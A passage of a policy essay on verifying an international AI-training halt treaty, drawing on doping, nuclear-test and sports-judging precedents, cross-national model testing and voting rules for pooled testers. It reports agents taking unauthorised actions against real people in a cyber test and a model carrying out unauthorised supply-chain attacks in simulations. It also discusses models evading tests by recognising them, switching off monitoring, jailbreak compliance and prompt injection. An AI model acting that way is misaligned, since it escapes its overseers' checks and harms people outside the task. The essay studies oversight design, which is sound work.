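In the first three days of January 2021, China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, collected 60 urine samples at a national swimming meet. Of these, 28, from 23 swimmers, contained trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. CHINADA investigated with the help of state authorities and decided in June that the swimmers had not broken the rules. It concluded that they had probably swallowed the drug unknowingly at their hotel, where investigators had found traces in the kitchen. Neither WADA nor the international swimming federation appealed. Several of the swimmers competed at the Tokyo Olympics that summer, and some won medals. The public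 learned of the case only in April 2024, from the *New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD.

The evidence for contamination was substantial. In a fact sheet republished by Sport Integrity Australia, the national anti-doping agency, as *WADA on contamination case involving Chinese swimmers* (2024), WADA pointed out that the swimmers came from different regions and clubs and that the amounts detected were consistently tiny. Several swimmers went from negative to positive within hours, which did not fit deliberate doping. Three swimmers who had stayed elsewhere tested negative.

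Everyone in the swimming case accepted the positive tests, and the argument was over what had caused them. WADA's chief scientist, Olivier Rabin, questioned whether a few micrograms in a kitchen could have contaminated so many people. He accepted the contamination explanation because he had no solid evidence to exclude it, according to ABC News' *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'*. AI testers could face much the same choice when a developer offers an innocent explanation for a model's alarming behaviour.

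The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) accused WADA of letting China cover up the results. WADA then appointed Eric Cottier, a Swiss investigator, to examine whether it had shown bias towards China and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable. *Investigation Report* (Cottier, 2024) found no bias and considered the decision reasonable. But Cottier found that CHINADA had not applied certain rules, although in his view this did not change the outcome. He called WADA's silence about these breaches curious, and attributed that silence to expediency more than favouritism. WADA's records made his work harder because they were mostly overlapping email chains, with no minutes and no formal document recording the decision not to appeal.

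The review did not end the dispute. In *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA's Full Cottier Report*, Tygart objected that the investigation was too narrow and had left open whether the swimmers had doped. He wanted neutral third parties to choose both the investigator and the questions. Tygart had a conflict of interest as the head of a rival national agency, but his objection was sound. Cottier had examined how WADA handled the Chinese decision, so even a convincing report could not have shown whether CHINADA had shielded its swimmers. Tygart added that the failure to settle the question had unfairly left the athletes under suspicion when they might have done nothing wrong.

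By then, each side was accusing the other. In August 2024, Reuters revealed that USADA had let athletes who had doped keep competing while they worked as informants. In a statement reprinted by China Daily (2024), WADA said this broke the anti-doping code and counted at least three cases since 2011. China's agency, CHINADA, demanded an inquiry in its *Call for an Independent Investigation into USADA's Cover-Up of Anti-Doping Rule Violations* (2024). Tygart described WADA's criticism as an attempt to smear others and avoid questions about China. The informant cases had no bearing on how the drug reached the Chinese swimmers, but they made it harder for USADA to present itself as a neutral critic. NPR (2024) reported from the Paris Olympics that many athletes no longer trusted the system.

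The United States has withheld its WADA contributions since 2024, under both President Biden and President Trump. Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026) reports that it owed $11.4 million by November 2026, and traces the dispute to WADA's earlier handling of Russian doping. Because it missed the 2024 payment, the United States automatically lost its seat on WADA's executive committee and its vote on the reforms that followed.

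One of those reforms limits home testing. From January 2027, the host country's anti-doping agency will not help plan tests or choose whom to test at the Olympics, and where practicable its staff will not test their own country's athletes. The United States, which hosts the 2028 Games in Los Angeles, opposed the change because of the cost and logistics, according to Xinhua's *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026). Other parties had raised similar practical concerns, so the United States may not have been defending home advantage. But its government had spent two years protesting about a foreign agency's leniency, and it was now resisting limits on its own agency.

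The anti-doping system has survived all this. By September, WADA had collected 88% of the government contributions due for 2026, and it approved a larger budget for 2027 despite the unpaid American dues. It could manage without the American money because many other countries kept paying. If the United States stopped complying with a halt treaty, other countries' compliance could not make up for it, because American developers train most of the models the treaty would be meant to stop.

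## Testing by another country's body

A government that doubts a foreign testing body can test the foreign developer's models itself, as Germany tested Fiat's cars. Cross-national testing, in which one country's testing body tests another country's models, can take four forms. In outside testing, the tester uses a model that is already public. In invited testing, a developer gives a friendly country's testers deeper access, sometimes before release. In reciprocal testing, two rivals open their models to each other's testers. In third-country testing, a body from a country with little frontier AI industry of its own tests both rivals' models.

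Outside and invited testing are already common, but no rival governments are known to have let each other test unreleased frontier models. The case for reciprocal testing therefore rests mainly on nuclear precedents.

### What each arrangement would catch

The table sets the four arrangements against the ways in which a home body can shield a developer.

| Form of shielding | Outside testing | Invited testing | Reciprocal or third-country testing |
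|---|---|---|---|
| Not testing a model | Exposed after release | Exposed only if the developer offers the model | Exposed if testers can demand access |
| Testing too late | Missed | Missed unless access begins during training | Exposed if testers can demand access during training |
| Weak elicitation | Exposed after release | Exposed | Exposed |
| Warning the developer | Exposed after release, with fresh tests | Exposed, with fresh tests | Exposed, with fresh tests |
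| Generous interpretation | Exposed after release | Exposed | Exposed |
| Withholding a result | Exposed after release | Exposed if the tester may publish | Exposed if the tester may report to other members |

Testing by another country's body comes too late to halt the training that produced a dangerous model, and it never reaches a model that the developer keeps for internal use. Its main value, like that of scrutiny by independent researchers, is to deter lenient testing by the developer's own country. If the developer makes a model's weights downloadable, foreign testers can examine its internals and even train it further, but they can use a closed model only as customers do, with its safeguards on.

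Invited testers can work before release, but the developer decides which models they see and for how long, and testers who hope to be invited again may hesitate to embarrass the developer. They would also need checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that developers save during training, to find a danger in time for a halt. Testers from countries that test each other's models would have the strongest motive to search hard, but without a right to demand checkpoints, they would see only what the other side chose to show.

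A third country gains less from either a clean result or an alarm, but few such countries have enough skilled testers, and countries may disagree about whether a tester is neutral. China, for instance, would hardly regard the British institute as neutral when it assesses Chinese models jointly with its American counterpart, CAISI.

None of the four arrangements helps with a model whose existence the home country conceals.

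### A foreign tester's own motives

Under a collective trigger, a tester's strictness depends more on its country's stake in the AI industry than on whether the model is foreign. A finding against a foreign model also stops developers in the tester's own country, so its government loses as much as it would from a finding against a domestic model. In the illustrative model used earlier, its threshold for reporting a danger is therefore the same in both cases, 8.9% for a leading state and 3.3% for a typical one. The threshold falls to about 0.6% for a third country with hardly any AI industry to interrupt (H at 5 instead of 30).

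Under an own-firm trigger, a finding does not harm the foreign tester's country and may hold back a competitor. That country's threshold for reporting a finding is therefore effectively zero, and only concern for its reputation and fear of retaliation discourage a false alarm. If each country can halt the other's developers, fear of retaliation might restrain both, or one doubtful finding might provoke another.

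The best protection against invented findings is that testers who report bad behaviour can supply an example for others to check, which isn't possible for a clean result. If Chinese testers report that an American model switched off its monitoring, they can hand over the prompts, the settings and the full record, and American testers can repeat the run. A dishonest tester could provoke the behaviour with an instruction and leave it out of the record, so the developer's servers should keep their own log of the session. Repeating the run would expose an invented result, though it would not settle what the behaviour meant.

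### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published more tests of a rival country's models than any other government body is known to have published. NIST announced the first large comparison in September 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI ran three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks, including public ones and ones it had built with universities and other agencies. On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions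 planted in the material they were working on.

In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model matched American models about two months old in DeepSeek's published scores, but CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two sets of scores came from different benchmarks. On a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

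CAISI combined the scores using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance.

A tester could have produced either ranking by picking its benchmarks after seeing the scores. CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand, which removes that suspicion only if outsiders believe it did so. Private tests such as PortBench stop developers from preparing their models for them, but they also leave Beijing unable to check the scores.

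CAISI can test downloadable models without the developer's help. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the Chinese model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not substitute a safer version. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's own scores to check that the model was working properly. It also used a mathematics prompt that Z.ai had supplied, without which GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower. A hostile tester could have left out the prompt, and few readers would have noticed.

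GLM-5.2 was roughly as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an American model about six months older. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks step by step as an agent.

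The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows how much harder this work is without the weights. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights only by 27 July. The British and American institutes reported on 23 July. Because of how K3 was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so NIST gave K3 a wider margin of error than the other models. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

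The two institutes also used The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint assessment, up from the 21% that CAISI had published two weeks earlier. The rise is nearly three times CAISI's stated standard error, so a change in the set-up is a more likely cause than chance. Even friendly testers using the same benchmark need to agree on the set-up before anyone makes a halt depend on a score.

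These assessments measured ability, resistance to misuse and, in some cases, political bias. None tested whether a model would deceive its developers or resist shutdown, which is the question that matters for a treaty about loss of control.

### When a minister announces the result

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the 2025 DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI ran the evaluation under an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan to study Chinese models, and measured how often models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives. It later applied a similar measure to Kimi K2 Thinking, whose answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

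Lutnick's language cannot change a score, and anyone with enough chips can download a DeepSeek model and repeat the public tests. But his language does make readers wonder whether CAISI would have published the opposite result. CAISI's later reports suggest that it would have. In 2025 it found that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that no publicly available attack had hijacked an agent running GLM-5.2, and called the model probably the most capable open-weight system at its release.

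The political framing does limited damage when the tested model is open. It would do much more if CAISI condemned an unreleased Chinese model under a treaty, because outsiders could not rerun the test and Beijing could point out that the minister responsible for CAISI had welcomed bad news about Chinese AI. Governments could easily reduce the problem by letting testers publish their results before ministers comment.

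### Chinese responses and Chinese tests

No Chinese official appears to have answered CAISI's evaluations directly. Beijing has responded instead to accusations that Chinese companies improved their models through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. After Americans accused Moonshot of distilling their models to build Kimi K3, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the claim in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in September the ministry dismissed a wider American advisory as groundless and accused Washington of seeking an AI monopoly.

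Chinese scholars have criticised the American approach to testing more generally. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argued that American institutions write most of the standards for judging American products, and that terms such as "safety case" have served to protect chosen firms and control access to markets. Dong wrote that, seen from Beijing, an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models cannot be separated from those companies' interests. Dong did not identify a wrong result, so the argument is more about who sets the tests than about their accuracy. But Dong conceded that Washington has little reason to rely on safety pledges that no outsider can verify, and proposed repeatable third-party tests that would not expose model weights.

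Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has suggested exploring mutual international recognition of evaluation results, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Recognition would avoid duplicate testing, but it would require each country to accept the results of the other's domestic tests. Without some right to retest, this would make it easier for a country to shield its own developers.

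Chinese researchers already test American models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) reports on 13 models tested for the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Eight were Chinese, and the American ones included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The tests covered cyberattack, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, and included a scenario in which a model is repeatedly threatened with termination. These tests are closer to what a loss-of-control treaty would need than CAISI's published work on Chinese models. However, the Shanghai researchers had no special access to the closed American models and could test them only after release.

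Another team, led from Fudan University in Shanghai, compared the safety of seven American and Chinese models and rated the American GPT-5.2 the most consistent (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*). Like CAISI's praise for GLM-5.2, this favourable rating of a rival's product is good evidence that the testers were not simply supporting their own side.

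### British tests of American models

UK AISI's testing of American developers' models is the closest thing to a working system of invited testing. The institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in the two years to the end of 2025. The developers cooperate voluntarily and sometimes provide a model before release, as Anthropic did with a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for alignment tests.

The access has let the institute track the most capable models closely in cyber tests. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, according to UK AISI, against 16 for the next best model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In December 2026 the institute announced that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2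 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run.

The institute also publishes results that developers would probably prefer not to see. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. UK AISI relied on OpenAI's goodwill for access, but in September 2026 it reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (which compromise software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both statements could be true, because a model can improve overall and get worse in one respect.

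British results also provide a check on CAISI's. The British institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the cyber ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to a model released about four months before it, so the two bodies roughly agreed.

British testers cannot force a developer to give them access to a model. A developer could withhold its most worrying model, and Britain could only complain.

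### How the superpowers settled a dispute over nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union once had a similar problem with nuclear explosions. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed on 3 July 1974, banned underground tests above 150 kilotons from March 1976. Neither country ratified it at the time, but both said they would respect the limit.

Americans estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. To convert a wave's strength into kilotons, they used a formula based largely on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits waves strongly, so an explosion there looked bigger than one of the same size in Nevada. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that failing to allow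 properly for this difference had led to false accusations of Soviet cheating. That year, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were likely violations.

Ordinary measurement error added to the confusion. The US State Department put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, but about as many American tests did too by the same methods. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, showed why random error would not have hidden cheating for long. A 300-kiloton explosion had one chance in 40 of appearing legal, and two such explosions had one chance in 1,600 of both appearing legal. A constant bias does not average out over repeated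 tests, so it makes a country that is obeying the limit look guilty year after year.

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet nuclear tests on site with a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. They calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. To allow this, Soviet officials would have to admit American staff and equipment to a nuclear weapons site.

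In 1987, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. They decided that both sides would measure the same explosions and compare methods, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Scientists from both countries attended both. The White House said the experiment had shown that CORRTEX was effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988).

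The experiment also supported the seismologists. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Semipalatinsk explosion, very close to the on-site measurements. They saw this as confirming earlier work that had found the Soviet Union in compliance. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules on 1 June 1990. The Senate then approved the treaty 98 to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, and it entered into force on 11 December, 16 years after it was signed.

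American and Chinese AI testers could copy the joint experiment now by testing the same open-weight model separately, comparing their scores and finding out why they differ. They might discover the kind of bias of which the mathematics prompt for GLM-5.2 is a small example. Such an exercise would expose no secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes shared protocols and research on verification as among the safer subjects for rivals to work on together. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) has also suggested that the two countries share approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, including a model's ability to evade control.

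The comparison with nuclear test monitoring is limited because seismic waves cross borders whether or not a government cooperates, while nothing that leaves a data centre reveals whether a model is misaligned. Misalignment also can't be measured as a single number, as the size of an explosion can, and a model, unlike a bomb, may behave differently when it is being tested. A joint exercise would show whether two testing bodies agree about a public model, but each would still need access to the other side's unreleased models.

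### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Rivals have sometimes granted that kind of access permanently. In the 1970s and 1980s, Argentina and Brazil each developed uranium enrichment in secret, and each feared that the other wanted a bomb. After both returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1991 the two countries set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine facilities and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects both countries, so neither depends entirely on its neighbour.

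Inspectors do not need to see everything. Brazil placed panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect their design, which led to a dispute with the IAEA in 2004. The two sides agreed on a system that let inspectors account for the uranium without a full view of the machines. A foreign AI tester might similarly examine how a model behaves without seeing its weights.

Still, Argentina and Brazil had largely decided against nuclear weapons before they let each other's inspectors in, and the inspections helped each to prove it. The United States and China both want the most powerful AI, so an ABACC for AI would have to work between governments that are still racing to build it.

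### Stolen weights and military secrets

The most obvious objection to foreign testing is the risk of theft. A tester with a copy of the weights could pass them to developers in its own country, and nobody could take them back. But many tests do not need a copy. Even CAISI tests American models through cloud services, with the developers' outer safeguards switched off to measure what the models can do. A foreign tester could work the same way while the weights stayed on the developer's machines.

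That would not remove the risk, because a model's answers are valuable too. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, each limited to 100 million tokens, can use up to a billion tokens. A government that already accuses Chinese companies of distillation would be reluctant to let Chinese testers take home records of that size. The testers could instead read the records on the developer's premises and leave with only their conclusions and a few agreed extracts. Tests that examine or alter the weights would need stronger protection.

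Foreign testing might also expose military work. A tester could learn what a rival's model can do in a cyberattack. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers could also leak sensitive information to the other side. They add that joint work could let hostile participants plant backdoors in shared systems.

Arms controllers dealt with a similar problem by choosing methods that revealed little beyond the size of an explosion. Lamb explains that they generally rejected analysis of radioactive debris, partly because it could disclose a weapon's design. An AI agreement could likewise limit foreign testers to testing for loss of control and leave tests of weapons knowledge to the home country's body. This would work less well for models that armed forces train for their own use. A government can move dangerous training into a military programme if the agreement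 excludes these models, but it may refuse to sign an agreement that includes them.

The host also has to trust the tester's security. In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Dong counts 19 such actions by agents running Anthropic and OpenAI models, none known to have caused harm. The institute has since tightened its security. If a Chinese institute had been testing these American models, Washington might well have suspected sabotage.

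### Testing a model without taking it away

A mutually verified data centre is meant to answer all of these objections. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a facility checked by both sides that can run computations without revealing the private data involved. For a test there, both countries might first inspect the building, the chips and the software, before anything secret arrives. The developer would then bring an encrypted copy of its model, and the foreign tester would bring tests the developer has not seen. The machines would run the tests and release only a result in a form both sides agreed on beforehand. Inspectors from both countries would then watch the staff erase the model and the tests.

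Letting only a small amount of information out protects the weights. A score from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information. A model with a trillion weights, at eight bits each, takes up eight trillion bits, so a tester could not smuggle the model out through scores. But a score is seldom enough when testing for misalignment. Testers need to read what the model did, change the scenario and try again, and every page they take away reveals more. One compromise would be to let them work inside the centre but leave without notes or devices. Each side would also need to make sure that the other's software contained no hidden way to copy secrets, even though some of that software would itself be secret.

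The centre would not by itself prove that the developer had brought the right model, because a country could train a dangerous model and submit a harmless one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checking test results from three other tasks: confirming that a model came from the training its developer declared, accounting for all the work done in known data centres, and ruling out hidden ones. For the first two, inspectors might use security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, or power meters. Harack and colleagues would likewise install special verification hardware in ordinary data centres.

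Much of this does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort, which means late 2031 if the work began now. Baker and colleagues say that someone still has to build, among other things, small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. They expect that cheats could get round the chip-based and device-based methods until research has advanced substantially. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by a joint American, Chinese and European team, also describes the available methods as varying in maturity and calls for more testing. Some money may follow, as leading figures from the major developers asked the US government in July to support such tools, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

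Methods that rely on people could start sooner. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the closest to ready because they need no new technology, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Foreign testers could also work under escort at a developer's site, using its machines. They would have to trust that those machines were running the real model, which the verified data centre and its monitoring hardware are meant to confirm.

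## Pooled testing and the rules for combining results

Replacing the home body with one foreign tester exchanges one government's interests for another's. Pooled testing instead uses testers from several countries, so no single government decides whether a model passes. It takes three forms. In independent testing, each country's body runs its own tests on the same model and then votes. In joint testing, the bodies design and run one test together and issue one result. With a single authority, the member countries set up an international organisation whose own staff do the testing.

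Independent testing gives the members several separate chances to find a danger, but each testing body needs access to the model. If five countries test it, the developer needs five sets of protections for secure foreign access. Joint testing needs only one set, and small institutes can draw on the skills of large ones. But an error in the joint test goes straight into the result, and the home body can push for an easy test while the members are still designing it. A single authority also needs only one point of access, and its staff would not work for the developer's government, though governments would still appoint its head and fund it.

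### A worked example with five testers

Suppose five bodies test a model independently. Four are honest and competent, and each flags a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. The fifth, the home body, avoids finding models dangerous, so it flags only 20% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones. These rates are invented, but they show how much the overall finding depends on the decision rule used to combine the five results.

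| Votes needed for a finding | Dangerous models caught | Safe models halted |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 8% | Almost none |
| Three of five | 85% | 0.5% |
| Two of five | 98% | 6% |
| Any one | 99.9% | 36% |

A unanimity rule gives the home body a veto, so however good the other testers are, the pool can catch at most the 20% of dangerous models that the home body is willing to condemn. A majority rule works much better because the four honest bodies provide the three necessary votes by themselves in 82% of cases.

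Letting any one tester stop training catches nearly every dangerous model but halts more than a third of the safe ones. Even low false-alarm rates add up. If the members test ten safe models in a year, the chance of at least one unnecessary halt is about 5% under the majority rule, 45% if two votes are enough, and 99% if one is.

The majority rule is fragile if the home country has allies among the countries doing the testing. Two of the honest bodies might belong to close allies that rely on the home country for military protection or for access to its models. If those two bodies become as lenient as the home body, the majority rule catches only about 35% of dangerous models. If they copy the home body's vote, it catches 20%, because those three votes form a majority. A two-vote rule is much more robust, catching 80% if the three lenient bodies judge separately and 71% if they vote as a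 bloc.

A treaty could also bar the home body from voting. If any two of the other four bodies can make a finding, they catch 97% of dangerous models, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. Most of the improvement over the five-body majority comes from requiring fewer votes. If three of the four had to agree, they would catch 82%, slightly less than the majority of five. Excluding the home body adds little because, when a fixed number of votes is enough for a finding, a lenient body can withhold its own vote but cannot cancel the others.

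However, a two-vote rule also makes a hostile tester more powerful. If one of the four foreign bodies belongs to a rival that judges every model dangerous, and the home body keeps its vote, a two-vote rule would halt 29% of safe models. A majority rule would halt only 3% and still catch 92% of dangerous ones, because the lenient home body and the hostile rival roughly offset each other. Excluding both and letting any two of the three neutral bodies decide gives almost the same result, catching 90% of dangerous models and halting 3% of safe ones. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore give both countries a vote with little loss of accuracy if it had enough neutral members, though finding them may be the hardest part.

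### When testers share their methods

These calculations assume that one tester's mistake does not make another's more likely. But testers share much of their software and many of their benchmarks, and any of these can mislead them all at once. A model that recognises a widely used test and behaves well during it could get past every tester that relies on that test.

For example, 15% of dangerous models might defeat the shared method completely, while each honest body catches 94% of the rest. Each body still catches 80% overall, as before. But a rule requiring two votes out of four now catches 85% of dangerous models instead of 97%, and adding more testers with the same method cannot raise that figure. In a joint test, all the members use one method by design, so there is no independent check.

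Some of this overlap comes from good practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government testing bodies that ran the 2025 joint exercise, recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders when they compare models. It allows more variation in prompts and settings, since a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about another. This is sensible advice for comparing scores, but in a vote on whether to halt training, a shared AI grader that misses a certain kind of deception would give every tester the same wrong answer.

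A pool would do better to agree on a common definition of the halt condition and let each body develop its own tests for it. The bodies would then disagree more often, and a government that disliked a finding could cite the clean results to argue that the danger was doubtful. But when the bodies did agree, their agreement would be much stronger evidence than if they had all run the same test.

### How testers adapt to the rule

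Even honest testers may not vote according to their own results. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) examined this problem in juries. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote makes a difference only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who leans towards acquittal can reason that, if this vote matters, the others must all have seen signs of guilt, so the defendant is probably guilty. The juror then votes to convict despite his or her own view of the evidence. In the model, if many jurors reason like this, unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person.

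The same reasoning applies to a pool of AI testers. Each of the four honest bodies in the example starts with the 30% estimate of danger used earlier. The table shows how likely the model is to be dangerous in the one situation where a body's vote decides the outcome, assuming the others vote according to their results.

| Votes needed, out of four | If the body's own result was alarming | If its own result was clean |
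|---|---|---|
| One | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Two | 58% | 3.6% |
| Three | 98% | 58% |
| Four | 99.9% | 98% |

A body has no reason to misreport if its government's threshold for wanting a halt lies between the two figures in a given row. In the earlier model, a leading state under a collective trigger wanted a halt when the chance of danger was above 8.9%. Such a state would vote according to its results only if a halt required two votes. If one vote were enough, it would hide an alarming result, because its vote would matter only when the three other bodies had found nothing. If three or four votes were required, it would vote for a halt even after a clean result.

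A typical state, with a threshold of 3.3%, would report honestly under a one-vote rule and come very close to doing so under a two-vote rule. If the bodies began with a 5% estimate of danger instead of 30%, both kinds of state would report honestly under the two-vote rule, and neither would under the one-vote rule. The best number of votes to require therefore depends on how common the members think dangerous models are, which they will probably disagree about. But the two-vote rule does well in most of these cases, and it also worked best against lenient allies.

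Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) replied that real juries differ from the model in two ways. A jury that can't reach a verdict leads to a new trial, and jurors talk before voting. With either feature, jurors who want broadly similar things can vote honestly, and unanimity can then work well. Testers could likewise share their evidence before voting and run more tests if they were split. But the requirement that they want similar things is demanding, because a home government that would lose an industry and a rival that would gain from the loss have good reasons to mislead each other during the discussion.

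### Judges who score their own country's athletes

Sport provides the most data on how experts on international panels assess their compatriots. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, Zitzewitz (2006) found that judges in both figure skating and ski jumping gave higher scores to athletes from their own countries. In ski jumping, the other four judges marked these athletes down slightly, which cancelled the advantage, whereas in figure skating the other judges marked them up as well. Zitzewitz took this as a sign of vote trading, in which judges agree to support one another's athletes, and thought that vote trading accounted for most of the benefit of having a compatriot on the panel.

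Zitzewitz (2014) explained in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* that the two sports also chose their Olympic judges differently. Ski jumping's international federation picked the judges and tended to pick the least biased. In figure skating, national federations picked them and tended to pick the most biased. Accordingly, ski jumping judges showed less favouritism at minor competitions, where they were still hoping to be selected for the Olympics, while skating judges showed more. An AI pool would be closer to the skating system, because national governments would appoint most of the testers. An agreement could copy ski jumping by having each country nominate several testers and an international official choose among them.

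Later research has made the contrast between the sports less clear. In *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski studied ski jumping from the 2010/11 to 2016/17 seasons. They confirmed that judges favoured compatriots, but found no significant evidence that the other judges adjusted their scores in response. The favouritism was larger among judges from more corrupt countries. According to Science Norway, it came to 0.22 points for one country, compared with a typical difference of about 0.3 between judges' scores for the same jump.

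The evidence for vote trading is also thin. Braeunig's review of the field, *National bias in international sports judging* (2025), found only one statistical study that touched on it, and that study could not separate vote trading from simple favouritism. The combined effect was no larger than the favouritism other researchers had measured on its own. In the most notorious case, the 2002 Olympic pairs event, a French judge admitted to a deal and then retracted the admission, but analysts found no direct trace of a deal in the scores. The sports research therefore gives strong evidence that experts favour their own side, but much weaker evidence about how their colleagues respond.

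#### Hiding the judges' names

After the 2002 scandal, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which score. It argued that judges could then break a corrupt deal without their partners finding out. Secrecy also made it much harder for outsiders to spot favouritism. Zitzewitz (2014), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew by about 20% after the change.

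That figure needs some caution, because the skating union changed the scoring system and the size of the panel during the same period. The result also depends on how the advantage is measured. According to Braeunig's review, the advantage was 17.8% of the usual difference between judges' scores for the same performance under the old scoring system, and 13.7% under the new one. At the least, there is no good evidence that anonymity made the judging fairer.

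Publishing scores with the judges' names can help outsiders catch bias. After the 2018 Winter Olympics, the skating union suspended two Chinese judges for favouring their compatriots, one for two years and the other for one year. BuzzFeed News had already identified both in an analysis of competition scores, along with 14 other judges who consistently preferred skaters from their home countries.

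An AI pool would face the same choice. Secret votes would protect a body from blame for stopping training worldwide, and an ally's institute could vote against the home country's developer without its government having to answer for it. But they would also hide the fact that a body never votes against its friends. As a compromise, the pool could publish the total immediately and each body's vote a year or two later. Governments could still punish an institute when its vote came out, but by then the urgent argument about the halt would be over.

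#### Dropping the highest and lowest scores

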